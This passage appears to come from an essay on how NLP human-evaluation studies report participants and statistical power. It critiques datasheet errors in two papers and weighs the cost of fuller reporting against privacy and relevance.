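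The team apparently chose the two methods because they had performed best, so the power figure probably depends on the observed results and has the usual weaknesses of a calculation made after the fact. Reporting such a low number was still honest. The datasheet has "For preregistration" in place of a link to the paper, although the team states in a later answer that it didn't preregister the design. Under other characteristics, the team gives the students' minimum year of study and their interest in insurance law, but no ages or genders.

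A posted version of *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025), another paper with the same lead author, has an unfinished answer in its datasheet. Twelve people judged which of two French sentences was grammatical, and the datasheet gives "a statistical power of X" for a comparison between models "X and Y". The rest of the sentence is almost identical to the one in *JUDGEBERT*, so the team probably reused its earlier text and forgot to fill in the values. A later version may correct this.

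Both teams used the form from *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021), which had one text box for statistical power. Version 3.0 has separate boxes for the method, the value and the code. Its online tool flags blank fields but would probably accept an "X". Two datasheets are too few to show how often such mistakes happen, but a reviewer who read either form would have found the mistake within minutes.

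### Is the extra reporting worth the time?

The objection about time is strongest for the full datasheet. Shimorina and Belz (2022) themselves called the effort of completing it "substantial". Researchers must complete one part once for each quality that participants rate, which would mean 11 times for the creativity study. Belz and Thomson reply that the work becomes much quicker with practice. They also recommend completing the form before the study begins, when researchers can still fix any design problems it exposes.

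Reporting the minimum takes much less work, because a team already needs most of the numbers to pay people, exclude invalid responses and run the analysis. Leaving them out shifts the work to readers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimated that extracting and checking the details of 41 papers by hand cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 per paper. At least two people read each paper, so clear reporting wouldn't have eliminated that cost, but it would have left them less to search for and argue about.

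No fixed list of participant traits suits every task. Political views may affect how people judge a summary of an election but probably not whether they notice a wrong date. Kunilovskaya and colleagues therefore added five demographic details to their score only for tasks about subjective language and social meaning. Researchers who collect every trait on a long form also gather private information they may never use.

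The participant details a report should include depend on the study. In a study of readers' preferences, their age, language and experience with AI are almost always worth reporting. If three trained annotators check summaries for invented facts, the report should describe their training, their knowledge of the subject and whether they helped to build the system. Their exact ages and genders would add little to the evidence and could make all three identifiable.
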